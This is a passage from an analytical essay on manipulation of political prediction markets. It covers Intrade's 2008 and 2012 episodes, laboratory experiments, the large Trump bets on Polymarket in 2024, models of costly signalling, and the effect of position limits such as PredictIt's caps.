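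None of the four had a lasting effect. Rhode and Strumpf found that the price also returned to roughly its earlier level after the two debate-night falls, although news from the debates makes those harder to interpret. The September attack may have cost the seller very little, because the price took most of an hour to recover. They calculate that the seller could at best have bought the contracts back at a 4% profit.

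In May 2007, someone on Intrade kept a price up for longer, about a week. *Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets* (Newman, 2010) reports that the contract on Hillary Clinton winning the presidency jumped to 40 after trading between 23 and 26. Intrade quoted prices from 0 to 100, though each contract paid $10. The effort cost roughly $10,000 over two weeks.

Eric Zitzewitz noticed at the time that the new price was inconsistent with the prices of related contracts. Contracts on Clinton, Barack Obama, Al Gore and John Edwards winning the presidency sold for 69 in total, while a contract on any Democrat winning cost 56. A trader could sell the first four contracts, buy the last and be sure of a profit of at least 13 points. But the trader might have to wait for the profit until the election, eighteen months away.

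The next episode involved far more money. In September 2008, large orders began to lift John McCain's price on Intrade at quiet times of day. Rothschild and Wolfers (2008), in *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook*, list four of them from one week:

| When | McCain's price before | McCain's price after |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, about 8 a.m. | 47 | 51 |
| Tuesday, about 8 p.m. | 48 | 51 |
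| Wednesday, 11 p.m. | 43 | 46 |
| Thursday, 11 p.m. | 42 | 47 |

The price drifted back after each burst of buying, though perhaps not all the way. By Thursday the buyer was starting from a price five points lower than on Tuesday morning, so the purchases had not stopped the price from falling.

Obama's price on Intrade nevertheless stayed well below his price on Betfair, a much larger British betting exchange. Newman reports prices of 52 on Intrade and 62 on Betfair on 24 September, and Rothschild and Wolfers report 64 and 74 about a week later. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) reports that the gap had closed by mid-October. Prices for individual states were similar, however. Obama's chance of winning Colorado was 68% on both exchanges, which suggests that Intrade's customers did not simply favour McCain more than Betfair's did.

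Intrade investigated and spoke to the buyer. In a public statement, Intrade (2008) said that a single "institutional" member had caused most of the unusual movements, was using the market to manage business risks and had broken no rules. But *Intrade Market Manipulation?* (2008) quotes a press report saying that Intrade's investigation had revealed an investor spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to boost McCain's chances artificially.

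A business could have bought McCain contracts as a hedge. A post on Midas Oracle pointed to a company that resold political advertising time and gave refunds to customers whose candidate lost. If it had sold more advertising to Obama's side, a McCain victory would have been expensive, and McCain contracts would have insured against it. The timing of the purchases counts against this explanation, because a hedger wants a low price and should buy when there are plenty of sellers.

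But Newman also cites the election analyst Nate Silver, who observed that the same trader was buying Clinton contracts months after she had lost the nomination. Those contracts would pay if something forced Obama out of the race and Clinton won in his place. Buying them would not have improved McCain's public image.

### The account that lost $6.9 million

The 2012 campaign began with a push that looked like the earlier ones. At 9:57 a.m. on 23 October, Mitt Romney's price on Intrade rose from 41 to 49 within seconds, then fell back over the next six minutes. The economist Justin Wolfers estimated that the buyer had spent $17,800 and lost $1,250, according to International Business Times' *Massive Position On Intrade Presidential Betting Markets Causes Wild Swing, Some Suspect*. Wolfers could not tell whether the purchase was manipulation or a typing error, and Free Systems knows of no one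 who has since confirmed the buyer's identity.

The economist Rajiv Sethi (2012) had a third explanation for what was apparently the same spike. In a post written the day after the election, he blamed inexperienced traders who had heard a rumour that Donald Trump was about to make a dramatic announcement. He argued that a serious manipulator would place large standing orders in both the Romney and the Obama contracts and leave them there, rather than rush to buy one contract.

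For *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained a record of every trade in Intrade's market on the winner of the 2012 US presidential election, with an anonymous number for each of its 6,300 accounts. The account they call Trader B traded only on the two main candidates and bet for Romney or against Obama throughout. It made 22,738 trades and lost $6,882,186. The next largest loss in the market was $149,998.

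Trader B supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over the two years of trading, and about a third in the last two weeks (35.0%, according to Rothschild and Pennock). According to Sethi's *The Romney Whale* (2013), the trader lost about $4 million in those two weeks alone. Trader B held its typical contract for only six days before the market closed, so much of the buying came late.

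Unlike the McCain buyer, Trader B mostly posted standing orders and waited for other traders to accept them. Only 27% of the account's volume came from accepting other people's offers.

### How the floor and the ceiling worked

At about 3:30 p.m. on election day, Sethi noticed that Intrade's order books were lopsided. There were bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28 and 30, about ten times the number for sale. In the Obama market, more than 35,000 contracts were for sale at 70 to 71, with few bids.

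The Romney bids put a floor under his price, which could not fall below 28 until sellers had filled all 40,000 or the bidder had withdrawn them. The offers to sell Obama contracts put a ceiling on Obama's price in the same way.

The floor under Romney's price would have been harder to maintain without a ceiling on Obama's. Suppose Romney stays at 30 and bad news for him lifts Obama to 80. A trader can then sell one contract on each candidate, collect 110 and pay out only 100. Intrade had automated programs that searched for such trades. The busiest made nearly 70,000 trades and earned $61,871 while never risking more than $9,877. Such programs would have sold Romney contracts to Trader B until the bids ran out, and sold Obama contracts until his price fell. With Obama offered at 70 and Romney bid at 30, the two prices added up to 100, so selling both contracts would have made no profit.

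The orders were also cheap to maintain until someone accepted them. Intrade required a deposit equal to the most a trader could lose, which Rothschild and Sethi estimated at about $200,000 for the visible orders, down from Sethi's initial estimate of $240,000. Further bids at steadily lower prices showed potential sellers that even a large sale would not make the price collapse.

A determined buyer could still clear a large sell offer. On the day before the election, someone offered about 10,000 Obama contracts just above 67, and a single buyer took them all. That evening, Igor Z (2012), in *Prediction Markets*, found Obama contracts on sale at 67.6, with about $50,000 worth available at prices up to 70. Betfair's odds implied a 78% chance that Obama would win.

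### Election night

Through the afternoon and evening of 6 November, Obama's price rose on Betfair as news came in. On Intrade it hardly moved, despite heavy trading. The difference between the two prices peaked at more than 23 points at 8:05 p.m.

Between 7:30 and 9 p.m., Trader B spent over $375,000 to keep the prices where they were. At about $3 each, that would have bought about 125,000 Romney contracts or the equivalent bets against Obama. If Betfair's price was right when the gap was widest, Trader B was then paying about $3 for bets worth about 70 cents, losing more than three quarters of each dollar on average.

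Trader B stopped trading at about 9 p.m. Obama's price on Intrade shot up to Betfair's level, and Romney's dropped into single figures within minutes. About an hour later Trader B came back, supporting Romney at a much lower price, and a gap between the two exchanges opened again.

A reader of Sethi's blog suggested that news had caused the jump, since broadcasters called Pennsylvania for Obama at about 9 p.m. Sethi replied that the floor had broken a few minutes before the call. The comparison with Betfair is stronger evidence than the timing, because traders there had the same news all evening and their price had moved long before. The gap between the two markets also closed when Trader B left and reopened when the account returned, which would be unlikely if its orders had no effect.

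Trader B's effect on the price before election day is harder to estimate. Obama contracts were more than five points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair on 64 of the last 85 days. But Rothschild and Pennock also found them cheaper on Intrade on all but two days of 2012, and traced similar differences back to March 2011. Trader B bought too late to explain most of these differences. Rothschild and Sethi claim only that the account may have sustained a modest distortion for several days and a larger one in the final hours. They saw the same lopsided order books during Hurricane Sandy, a week before the vote.

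The $6.9 million also overstates what the distortion cost. Much of that money would have bought fairly priced bets on Romney, which happened to lose. Rothschild and Pennock estimate that in the last two weeks Trader B paid about 30 for contracts that cost about 23 on Betfair. If Betfair's price was right, the expected loss on the $4 million spent in those two weeks was a little over $900,000. Robert Wiblin had guessed from trading volumes alone, in his Overcoming Bias post *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* (2012), that a person willing to lose $1 million could have produced the gap.

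Other traders did collect this money, as Hanson's argument predicts. The most successful account risked up to $2.1 million, mostly on Obama, and made $867,059. That return corresponds to an average purchase price of about 71, close to Trader B's ceiling. But the account typically bought about 14 hours before the market closed. Much of the money that would correct the price therefore arrived on the last day, and Trader B absorbed enough of it to keep the price still until 9 p.m.

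### Why trading between the exchanges did not close the gap

On the afternoon of 3 October 2012, a trader could buy Romney at 19.6 on Betfair and sell him at 29.8 on Intrade. The two bets would make a profit of 10.2 cents per dollar of face value whoever won. The trader had to put up about 90 cents, so the return was around 11% in a month, before fees.

Fees were smaller than the gap. Betfair kept 2% to 5% of winnings and Intrade charged $5 a month. Rothschild and Pennock put the typical total cost at about 3% and the highest at about 6%. They tried the trade about three months before the election, investing $3,686 at randomly chosen times, and made 6.38% after transaction costs. Their trades had no measurable lasting effect on the gap. In two cases they bought every contract on offer at the best price, and within minutes the same number was on sale again.

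Getting money to the right exchange was a bigger obstacle. Betfair barred Americans, who were Intrade's main customers. Americans could not pay into Intrade by card, and a bank transfer took at least two days. Other customers could use cards, but only up to $2,000 in the first month and $5,000 after that. When Betfair's price began another climb at 7:30 on election night, filling the orders at just the three best prices in Intrade's Obama market would have taken over $100,000, more than anyone could send to the exchange in time.

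Traders also had to make full deposits on both exchanges, in two currencies, and trust that both would pay. It was reasonable to worry about payment, since Intrade froze all its accounts in March 2013 after finding irregularities in its books, and customers waited until November for their money.

Professional investors could have done all this, but the profit was too small to interest them. Rothschild and Pennock estimate that a patient trader could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the last few months of the campaign. Wiblin and his colleagues made about $500 each. PBS had described the opportunity in October.

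Wiblin thought manipulation was the most likely explanation, but saw a weakness in it. Nobody had moved a large sum to Intrade in advance, even though the gap had been open for weeks. The small profits only partly explain this, because someone who expected Trader B to keep buying could have planned to make a much larger profit.

By contrast, a later attempt on Polymarket failed, according to Naked Capitalism (2024). In September 2024, a group of traders bet heavily on Kamala Harris to keep her price above Donald Trump's for most of a three-hour window, because a second market paid out on which candidate was ahead for longer. One trader alone reportedly staked about $2.5 million, nearly seven times what Trader B spent in 90 minutes. People with money on Trump in the second market presumably had an extra reason to bet against the group, whereas Trader B's opponents could only make an ordinary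 profit.

### Belief, hedging or manipulation

Intrade never told the researchers who owned the account. The owner may have expected Romney to win, needed insurance against a Romney victory, or wanted to keep Romney's price high.

Someone who simply expected Romney to win should have bought on Betfair, where the same bet cost 20% to 25% less. Rothschild and Pennock conclude that the trader was not trying to make money on the exchange. Rothschild and Sethi are more cautious, because an American might have found it hard to use Betfair. They put more weight on the standing orders. On election night, anyone who heard bad news for Romney a few seconds early could sell to Trader B at the old price. A bettor who wanted a profit would normally withdraw large orders at such a time, but Trader B left them in place for hours.

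Still, standing orders can be innocent, because a person who wants a million contracts usually pays less by waiting for sellers than by chasing the price upwards. Betting on only one side was also ordinary, since 87% of accounts never changed sides. Supporters can be very optimistic, too. More than 30% of Barry Goldwater's voters in 1964 expected him to win, and he lost in a landslide. Polymarket's largest Trump backer in 2024 attracted similar suspicions but seems to have been betting for profit.

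The trader seems less likely to have been hedging, at least against the stock market as a whole. In 2004, US share prices had risen and fallen with Bush's chances, so an investor who stood to lose from rising shares might have expected Romney contracts to offset the loss. But share prices fell slightly on the day of the first 2012 debate, when Obama's price dropped from 71 to about 65, and they rose modestly when he won. Romney contracts would therefore have been a useless hedge, and raising Romney's price would not have lifted the market. Rothschild and Sethi cannot rule out a hedge against something narrower, such as the shares of a particular company.

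The remaining explanation is political. Spending on the 2012 presidential race exceeded $2.6 billion, so a few million dollars to keep donors and volunteers hopeful would have been a small expense. Sethi suspected that the trader specifically wanted Romney's supporters in Colorado to see a price of 30 and think he was behind but not beaten. Polls there were open until 9 p.m., and Romney had almost no route to victory without the state. Sethi predicted that the floor would collapse when Colorado's polls closed, and it did.

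The trader's return an hour later fits this theory less well, because voting in Colorado was over. The trader could equally have been someone who still believed in Romney and was buying at a low price. Trading records cannot settle the question, because they do not show what the trader thought or what bets the trader held elsewhere. Rothschild and Sethi consider political manipulation the most plausible explanation.

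They also doubt that it achieved anything. Sethi posted a picture of the order book on Twitter that afternoon, and within about an hour it had reached well over 100,000 people through Wolfers and the broadcaster Chris Hayes. Anyone who looked at Betfair could see a different price. Trader B held Intrade's price for an evening, but probably misled few of the people following it closely.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

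Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of motive because the experimenters decide what the manipulators want. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) made conditions as favourable to manipulators as they could.

Eight people traded a share that would be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances. Each received a private hint that was right two times out of three. Someone who saw all eight hints could often be nearly certain of the share's value. If six hints pointed to 100, for example, the chance that it was worth 100 was about 94%. A separate group of forecasters saw no hints but watched the trading and divided a sum of money between the two outcomes, which showed how confident they were. Each session had twenty trading periods of three minutes.

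In the manipulated market, a manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 periods, with four people taking turns in the role. The manipulator knew the share's true value and had 1,200 units of experimental money, a third of the market's total, while each ordinary trader had 300. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, not on trading gains or losses. The others knew that a manipulator might be present but not when.

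The next table shows the correlation of prices and forecasts with the best estimate available from all eight hints. A correlation of 1 would mean that they moved perfectly with that estimate, and 0 that they were unrelated to it.

| Market | Average price and best estimate | Forecasts and best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight traders with 300 units each | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Eight traders with 450 units each | 0.59 | 0.64 |
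| Eight traders with 300 each, plus manipulators | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08, depending on forecasters' experience |

The second market had as much money as the third, but only ordinary traders held it. Prices there were still informative, so the extra money alone did not cause the failure. In the manipulated market, forecasters with no earlier experience did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their forecasts and the truth. Experienced forecasters did about as well as chance.

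The manipulators mostly made the price less informative rather than holding it at a false value. Without them, the average price was 71 when the share was worth 100 and 61 when it was worth nothing. With them, the averages were 59 and 55, a difference that was not statistically significant. That would be enough for someone who wants to hide the truth, like the terrorists discussed in the debate over the Policy Analysis Market, but not for a campaign that needs a particular price.

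The manipulators didn't need their subsidy very often, because they made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods they were active in. Ordinary traders lost 9% on average. Knowing the share's true value must have helped the manipulators, and few real sponsors have that advantage.

### Why earlier manipulators had failed

In the 2006 experiment and the one by Oprea and colleagues, manipulators received their bonus on top of their trading results, so any money they lost pushing the price came out of their own earnings. Several manipulators were also active at once, so each could save money by letting the others push the price and still receive the bonus if they succeeded. Deck and colleagues removed both restraints by ignoring trading losses when paying manipulators and letting only one act at a time.

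Other traders also knew less about what the manipulator wanted. In 2006 everyone knew that manipulators wanted higher prices, so other traders could discount high bids. Here the manipulator might want a higher or a lower price. Oprea and colleagues gave their manipulators a target unrelated to the share's value, so misleading the observers and informing them could sometimes require the same trades. The manipulators in the later experiment knew the truth and always had a reason to hide it.

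The experimenters changed all these things at once, so their results cannot show which mattered most. They also ran only one session of each kind, with eight traders, and a different eight might have coped better.

Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2010) tested a cheaper kind of manipulator, a program that bought early in each period and sold late, whatever the price. According to Deck and colleagues' summary, the program raised average prices only when the asset's value was low and some of the human traders knew it. It had no significant effect on the last price of the period. The program made money overall, while the human traders lost money. But unlike Trader B, which kept nearly everything it bought, the program reversed its effect on the price by selling what it had bought.

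The laboratory manipulators also had a larger share of the money than Trader B did. When Romney was priced between 30 and 40, his backers put up 30% to 40% of the money in each bet, so Trader B's 35% of their side was between 10% and 14% of the total. That was enough to hold the price for a few hours on election night, when nobody could bring in new funds.

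## Can other traders tell a manipulator from an informed buyer?

Traders push a price back only if they think the person who moved it knows no more than they do. If they mistake a sponsor for an informed buyer, they leave the false price alone or trade in the same direction. The opposite mistake leads them to bet against good information, so they lose money and keep the price from reflecting that information.

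A sponsor benefits even if the other traders only think the buyer might be informed. Suppose that log-utility traders with $1 million between them value a contract at 0.50, and an unknown buyer wants to hold the price at 0.60. If they are certain that the buyer knows nothing, the buyer needs $250,000. If they think the buyer is equally likely to know nothing or to have evidence for 0.60, they value the contract at 0.55 and bet half as much against it. The buyer then needs only $125,000.

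### The French trader of 2024

In October 2024, Polymarket traders had to judge whether a very large buyer was informed or was manipulating the price. Four accounts had put about $30 million on Donald Trump to win the presidential election, and his price had risen from roughly 50 cents at the start of the month to about 60. Other exchanges also had Trump ahead, but by less. Hot Air's *Too Weird to Check* (2024) asked whether someone had spent the money just to change the odds.

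There were good reasons to suspect manipulation. Blockchain records showed that money for all four accounts had come through the same cryptocurrency exchange, so one person probably controlled them. The owner was anonymous, all the bets favoured one candidate, and a higher price for that candidate was useful publicity in the last weeks of the campaign.

Polymarket investigated the accounts and said they belonged to a French national with long trading experience and a background in financial services. The trader, who called himself Théo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was betting his own money and had no political aims. "My intent is just making money," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The newspaper could not verify his claims. Polymarket's findings don't rule out a sponsor, since an experienced trader can also work for one.

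Théo said that polls missed "shy" Trump voters, who would not admit their choice to a pollster. He put Trump's chance of winning at 90% or more, according to The Blaze, and his chance of winning the popular vote at 65%. Some pollsters had asked people how their neighbours would vote, and Trump did better in those surveys. Théo commissioned one of his own, which confirmed the pattern, according to The Block. The press reported this only after the election, so in October other traders could see his purchases but not the evidence behind them.

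His belief also explains the size of his bet. A log-utility trader who puts the chance at 90% and can buy at 60 cents stakes three quarters of their wealth. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that his position eventually reached $45 million, and a stake of three quarters would mean he had about $60 million. In an interview reposted by Grey Swan Fraternity, Théo said his other trades had already made $16 million that year.

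Trump won, and Fortune (2024) reported a profit of about $40 million for the accounts Fredi9999, PrincessCaro, Theo4 and Michie. The analysis firm Chainalysis then linked nine accounts to the same person and put the profit at nearly $79 million, so anyone who had watched only the original four had seen about half of the profit.

### What one win can prove

A sponsor with no information could have made a similar profit. At 60 cents each, $30 million buys 50 million shares. If Trump's true chance was 50%, the buyer would have lost $5 million on average, but had a 50% chance of making $20 million.

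The result also does little to show whether 60 cents was the right price. An observer who had thought a 50% chance and a 60% chance equally plausible should, after Trump's victory, put the probability that 60% was right at about 55%. If 60% is right, it typically takes the outcomes of about 150 independent contracts to favour it over 50% by twenty to one, and presidential elections come every four years. Théo himself estimated that the price was still 30 cents too low.

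His method is easier to judge than his profit. He correctly predicted that Trump would win all the "blue wall" states of the industrial Midwest. But a single polling error across the region could have produced all of those wins and the popular-vote win too, so together they are little more evidence than one success. Comparing neighbour polls with ordinary ones over many elections would test the method better.

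### When a costly trade is convincing

Théo said he only wanted to make money, but a manipulator would have said the same, since saying it costs nothing. A trade can be convincing in some circumstances because it does cost money. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014), first presented in 2011, studied this in a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule.

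The motivating example is a health agency that will decide how many flu vaccines to buy based on a prediction market on how widespread flu will be. A vaccine maker trades first, then a second trader, who has separate information, sets the final price. The vaccine maker earns more if that price is high, and the second trader knows this.

In a scaled-up version of one of their numerical examples, b is $1,000 and the firm earns an extra $10 for each cent on the final price. An honest firm would set the price at 0.64 if its private news pointed to widespread flu, and at 0.54 if it did not. Convincing the second trader that the news is good adds 10 cents to the final price, which is worth $100 to the firm. But a firm with bad news loses only $21 on average by setting the price at 0.64 instead of 0.54. The second trader therefore has no reason to treat a price of 0.64 as evidence of good news.

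A firm whose news is good can solve this problem by pushing the price further, to about 0.75. That costs it $28 in expected trading profit. A firm with bad news would lose $100 by doing the same, because its shares would be worth less, and that loss would cancel everything it could gain. The second trader can therefore trust a price of 0.75 as a sign of good news, and sets a final price that reflects both traders' information. But anyone who reads the price between the two trades sees 0.75 when the firm's evidence supports only 0.64.

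Other traders can tell a firm with good news from one with bad news only if the firm with good news is willing to push the price at least as far as the other would. Chen and colleagues prove that it always is when the two traders' information is independent. They also construct a case in which the second trader's news is usually good when the firm's is bad. In that case, a firm with bad news gains more from being believed than a firm with good news does, so no trade can show which kind of firm made it.

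Even when a convincing trade exists, the firm may not make it. If the second trader treats any unexpected price as bad news, the firm may do best to set the same price whatever it knows. Chen and colleagues give reasons to think the outcome in which the price reveals what the firm knows is more likely, but both are mathematically possible.

The two are harder to tell apart when the second trader does not know whether the firm gains from a high price. An honest trader with good news moves the price to 0.64 and stops, because it has no reason to pay extra to be believed. A firm with bad news and vaccines to sell can make the same trade. Chen and colleagues prove that if the outside payoff is large enough, even the smallest chance that it exists means no equilibrium always separates these two traders. They do not measure how much information the final price loses, but the loss should be small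 if such payoffs are rare.

In Dimitrov and Sami's 2010 model, the trader's outside gain comes from a second market. The first market's price is as informative as it would be if she had seen only a noisier version of her own information.

With a full subsidy, a costly trade is no longer convincing. The firm with bad news stops short of 0.75 because it would lose too much, but the manipulator that Huang and Shoham describe does not care about losses, so no trade is too expensive for it to copy.

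Other traders can still consider how often real news would justify such a trade. Suppose that 5% of traders are manipulators who always trade as if they had the best possible news, and that 5% of honest traders really have news that good. By Huang and Shoham's formula, manipulators make slightly more than half of the trades that imply such news.

Most real markets are closer to the case where traders don't know each other's incentives. Chen and colleagues suggest that manipulators in the 2006 laboratory experiment could not have established credibility, because the other participants did not know who they were. Polymarket's traders in October 2024 did not know who Théo was either, or whether he had anything to gain from a high price.

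### Three signs and their innocent explanations

Traders who don't know someone's incentives have to judge them by their behaviour. Three habits make more sense for someone who wants to influence the price than for someone who wants to profit from the bet.

| Sign | Why it suggests manipulation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying where the contract is dearer | The same bet costs less elsewhere | The cheaper exchange may bar the buyer or refuse a bet that large |
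| Leaving large standing orders in place during news | Faster traders can fill them at an outdated price | The buyer may be inattentive, or think the news unimportant |
| Indifference to cost | The buyer gives up profit that patience would have saved | The buyer may be very confident, short of time or paying for insurance |

Théo bought on the exchange where Trump shares were most expensive, but this was weak evidence of manipulation. PredictIt was useless to him because it limited traders to a few thousand dollars per market, and Kalshi had only just begun to offer contracts on the election. Paying 60 cents also didn't show that he was indifferent to cost, if he really thought the shares were worth 90.

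Leaving standing orders in place after bad news is probably the most useful of the three signs. A sponsor cannot easily avoid it, because withdrawing the orders would let the price fall just when supporting it matters most. Part of the case against Trader B on Intrade was that the trader left large orders in place through election night. But this evidence appears late, because other traders have to wait for bad news to see it.

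Both manipulators and buyers who want a profit have reason to spread a bet over several accounts. A buyer who wants a profit can hide the size of the position from sellers who would otherwise raise their prices, while a manipulator can make one buyer look like several people who independently reached the same view.

A large trader can show several weak signs of manipulation and still probably not be a manipulator. Suppose that one large trader in fifty is a manipulator, and that each of three signs is three times as common among manipulators as among other large traders. If the signs were independent, a trader who showed all three would have about a 36% chance of being a manipulator. The true figure would be lower because the signs are not independent. An overconfident and careless bettor, for example, might show all three.

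Even when traders know that a buyer has an interest in the price, they can't tell from that alone whether the buyer is manipulating it or is informed. A campaign staffer told NPR (2026) that colleagues often bet on their own candidate after hearing about an unreleased poll, if the market's odds looked too low in comparison. To other traders, this would look like a campaign buying its own contracts for publicity, yet the purchases would move the price towards what the poll implied. Traders who treated everyone with a motive as a manipulator would ignore some of the best-informed people in the market.

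### The disputed Senate bets of November 2026

Public transaction records do not remove these ambiguities, as a dispute after this year's midterm elections showed. On 6 November, the *New York Times* reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large, profitable bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. A trader had placed them on Polymarket and Kalshi before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates, including a Michigan poll by the *Times* and Siena. This raised suspicion that the trader had seen poll results early.

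Two days later, *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) argued that big wagers on Senate races were not out of character for the trader, whose linked wallets had a long history of large, risky bets and complicated cryptocurrency investments. The trader had also bet on Michigan while the *Times*/Siena interviews were still under way, and had kept the positions until election day instead of selling when the polls came out. The *Times* had acknowledged both of these facts.

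None of this is decisive. A trader who wanted a quick profit from a leaked poll would normally sell once it became public, but one who learned from the leak that a candidate was stronger than people thought might reasonably hold on until the election. A trader who bet before the interviews had finished could not have known the poll's final result, but might still have seen early responses.

Researchers who look for suspicious bets among those that turned out well can also mistake lucky traders for informed ones. If 200 people each bet heavily on two races just before a poll in each, choosing sides by coin toss, about 50 will match both polls by luck, and the search will pick out those 50. The rest of an account's record is therefore important, because a history of similar bets that lost would make luck a better explanation.

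Even the order of events was uncertain. By matching blockchain deposits with trades on Kalshi, Abrams found that the same person might have bet $153,000 on the Nebraska race about ten minutes after its poll came out. If so, the bettor could have been reacting quickly to public news, without a leak. But Abrams inferred the match from amounts and times. Two experts who reviewed the analysis said the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

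## Do position limits and deeper markets help?

If other traders cannot reliably tell a manipulator from an informed buyer, an exchange can still cap how much any one trader may stake on a contract. This cap, called a position limit, applies whatever the trader's motive. The best test case is PredictIt, a political prediction market that Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand launched for American traders in 2014.

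### PredictIt's limits

PredictIt needed permission from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The CFTC's staff (2014) agreed not to recommend enforcement action as long as the market stayed small and made no profit. Each person could invest up to $850 in a contract, and each contract could have up to 5,000 traders.

Both limits were looser than those of the Iowa Electronic Markets, which allowed $500 a person and 2,000 traders per election. The university argued that contracts with little trading would let individual users skew the results. In 2012 the CFTC had refused to allow much larger election contracts on another exchange, Nadex. The staff thought PredictIt's low caps made it less of a threat to the integrity of elections.

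The CFTC (2022) later withdrew its permission, and nearly three years of litigation ended in July 2025 with a judgment for PredictIt (2025). That month the CFTC dropped the limit on the number of traders and raised the cap to the amount an individual may donate to a candidate per election, currently $3,500. PredictIt's general counsel, David Mason, said in a company statement that the new cap would prevent "billionaires from distorting the odds".

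### What a cap does to a sponsor

Suppose the $1 million held by the other traders in the earlier example belongs to a thousand people with $1,000 each. The sponsor still needs $400,000 to hold the price at 0.50. It would have to spread that money over 471 accounts if each were capped at $850, or 115 if the cap were $3,500. If the exchange checks identities, each account has to belong to a different person.

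The cap restricts a trader less in a race with many candidates, because it applies to each contract separately. In a field of ten, one account could put $850 on the sponsor's candidate and $850 against each of the other nine.

A campaign may also have hundreds of supporters willing to trade. When the Free Democrats in Berlin asked their members to buy in 1999, the plan did not depend on anyone making a large bet. A position limit therefore protects much better against one very rich trader than against a party that can mobilise its members.

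### What a cap does to everyone else

A trader who notices a false price faces the same limit. For most of its history, PredictIt also charged 10% of the profit on a winning trade and 5% of any money withdrawn. The table shows what one trader could expect to earn by betting the maximum against a false price when the correct price is 0.30, then withdrawing the money.

| Price held (0.30 is right) | $850 stake, before fees | $850 stake, after fees | $3,500 stake, after fees |
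|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | $65 | −$11 | −$45 |
| 0.40 | $142 | $54 | $224 |
| 0.50 | $340 | $224 | $922 |
| 0.70 | $1,133 | $902 | $3,715 |

Correcting a five-cent distortion loses money on average after fees, so other traders might do little to stop a sponsor who is satisfied with a distortion that small. The sponsor also pays fees but has already decided to bear losses. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the related point that informed traders can cover the exchange's fees only if there is enough uninformed money to bet against.

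Even when the pricing error is larger, a few hundred dollars will not pay for a private poll or a week of research. In Hanson's model, extra profit makes the price more accurate by paying for such research, and a cap removes most of that profit.

A cap also stops accurate traders from gaining influence as they win. Someone who has been right fifty times in a row can stake no more on a contract than a newcomer. The price then behaves more like a vote among traders, which protects it from a rich sponsor but not from a widely shared mistake.

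The limit on the number of traders did more harm than the cap on their stakes. Once a contract had 5,000 traders, nobody new could enter, however wrong the price was. When the CFTC dropped the limit, it cited academics' concern that some popular contracts had become illiquid and could not trade at market prices.

### Wrong prices on PredictIt

After news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner of the 2020 election, PredictIt contracts on Donald Trump kept trading at around 10 cents for weeks. A trader certain that Trump had lost could buy No shares at 90 cents. After PredictIt's two fees, each share returned about 94 cents. The largest permitted bet therefore earned about $38, and the trader had to wait for settlement to collect it.

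At a price of 5 cents, the same trade would have lost half a cent per share, so the fees alone could keep the price of an impossible event at about 5 cents. The small stakes help explain why few people bothered to push it down from 10 cents.

The fees and the cap do not explain why anyone was buying. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* cites Trump's claims of mass election fraud as a complication in judging the 2020 markets. Thousands of people who sincerely believed those claims could have kept the price up without a sponsor by staking a few hundred dollars each. Asterisk also reports that FiveThirtyEight's model beat PredictIt, Polymarket and Manifold in the 2022 midterms, so exchanges with very different rules shared some errors that year.

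None of this is evidence of manipulation. No published account appears to describe anyone holding a PredictIt price the way Trader B held Romney's on Intrade. The cap may have deterred such traders, but PredictIt may also have been too small to be worth manipulating, and a sponsor who paid a few hundred supporters to trade would have been hard to spot. The clearest test of deliberate manipulation under a cap is still the one on the Iowa markets in 2000, in which one trader's bets moved prices for a day at most.

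### PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket in 2024

In 2024 PredictIt still capped stakes at $850, while Polymarket let traders stake almost as much as they liked. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, compared more than 2,500 political markets on PredictIt, Polymarket, Kalshi and the Iowa Electronic Markets over the last five weeks of the presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

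PredictIt, the most restricted of the three exchanges, was the most accurate, but the exchanges listed different kinds of contracts. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many on things like the exact margin of victory or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), these contracts were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt remained more accurate than both.

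Kalshi's Jack Such rejected the method, telling DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the proper test is calibration, or whether events happen as often as their prices imply. This is a fair objection to the headline percentages. Suppose one exchange lists a hundred contracts at 0.93, another lists a hundred at 0.67, and every price is exactly right. The favoured outcome will happen about 93 times on the first exchange and 67 times on the second, only because the second exchange's questions are harder to predict. Clinton and Huang also used measures that penalise confident mistakes, but even a correctly priced coin toss scores badly on those.

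Clinton replied that accuracy was not really the point of the paper. He cared more that exchanges priced the same presidential contract differently, and that the daily changes in those prices were largely unrelated. On Polymarket, 58% of the national presidential markets tended to reverse a day's price movement the next day. Clinton concluded that traders were often responding to each other instead of to political news.

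Good Authority adds that on 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1. Fees often prevent traders from profiting from such gaps. Suppose a trader on PredictIt buys both contracts, one for 48 cents and the other for 49. One of them is sure to pay $1, which is 3 cents more than the pair cost, but the 10% fee on the winning contract's profit leaves the trader about 2 cents worse off.

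The comparison cannot show that PredictIt's cap made it more accurate, because PredictIt also had different customers, higher fees and a narrower choice of contracts, and many of the 2,500 markets depended on the same few results. The comparison does count against the idea that more money alone makes prices more accurate. Among markets of the same type, those with more trading were no more accurate.

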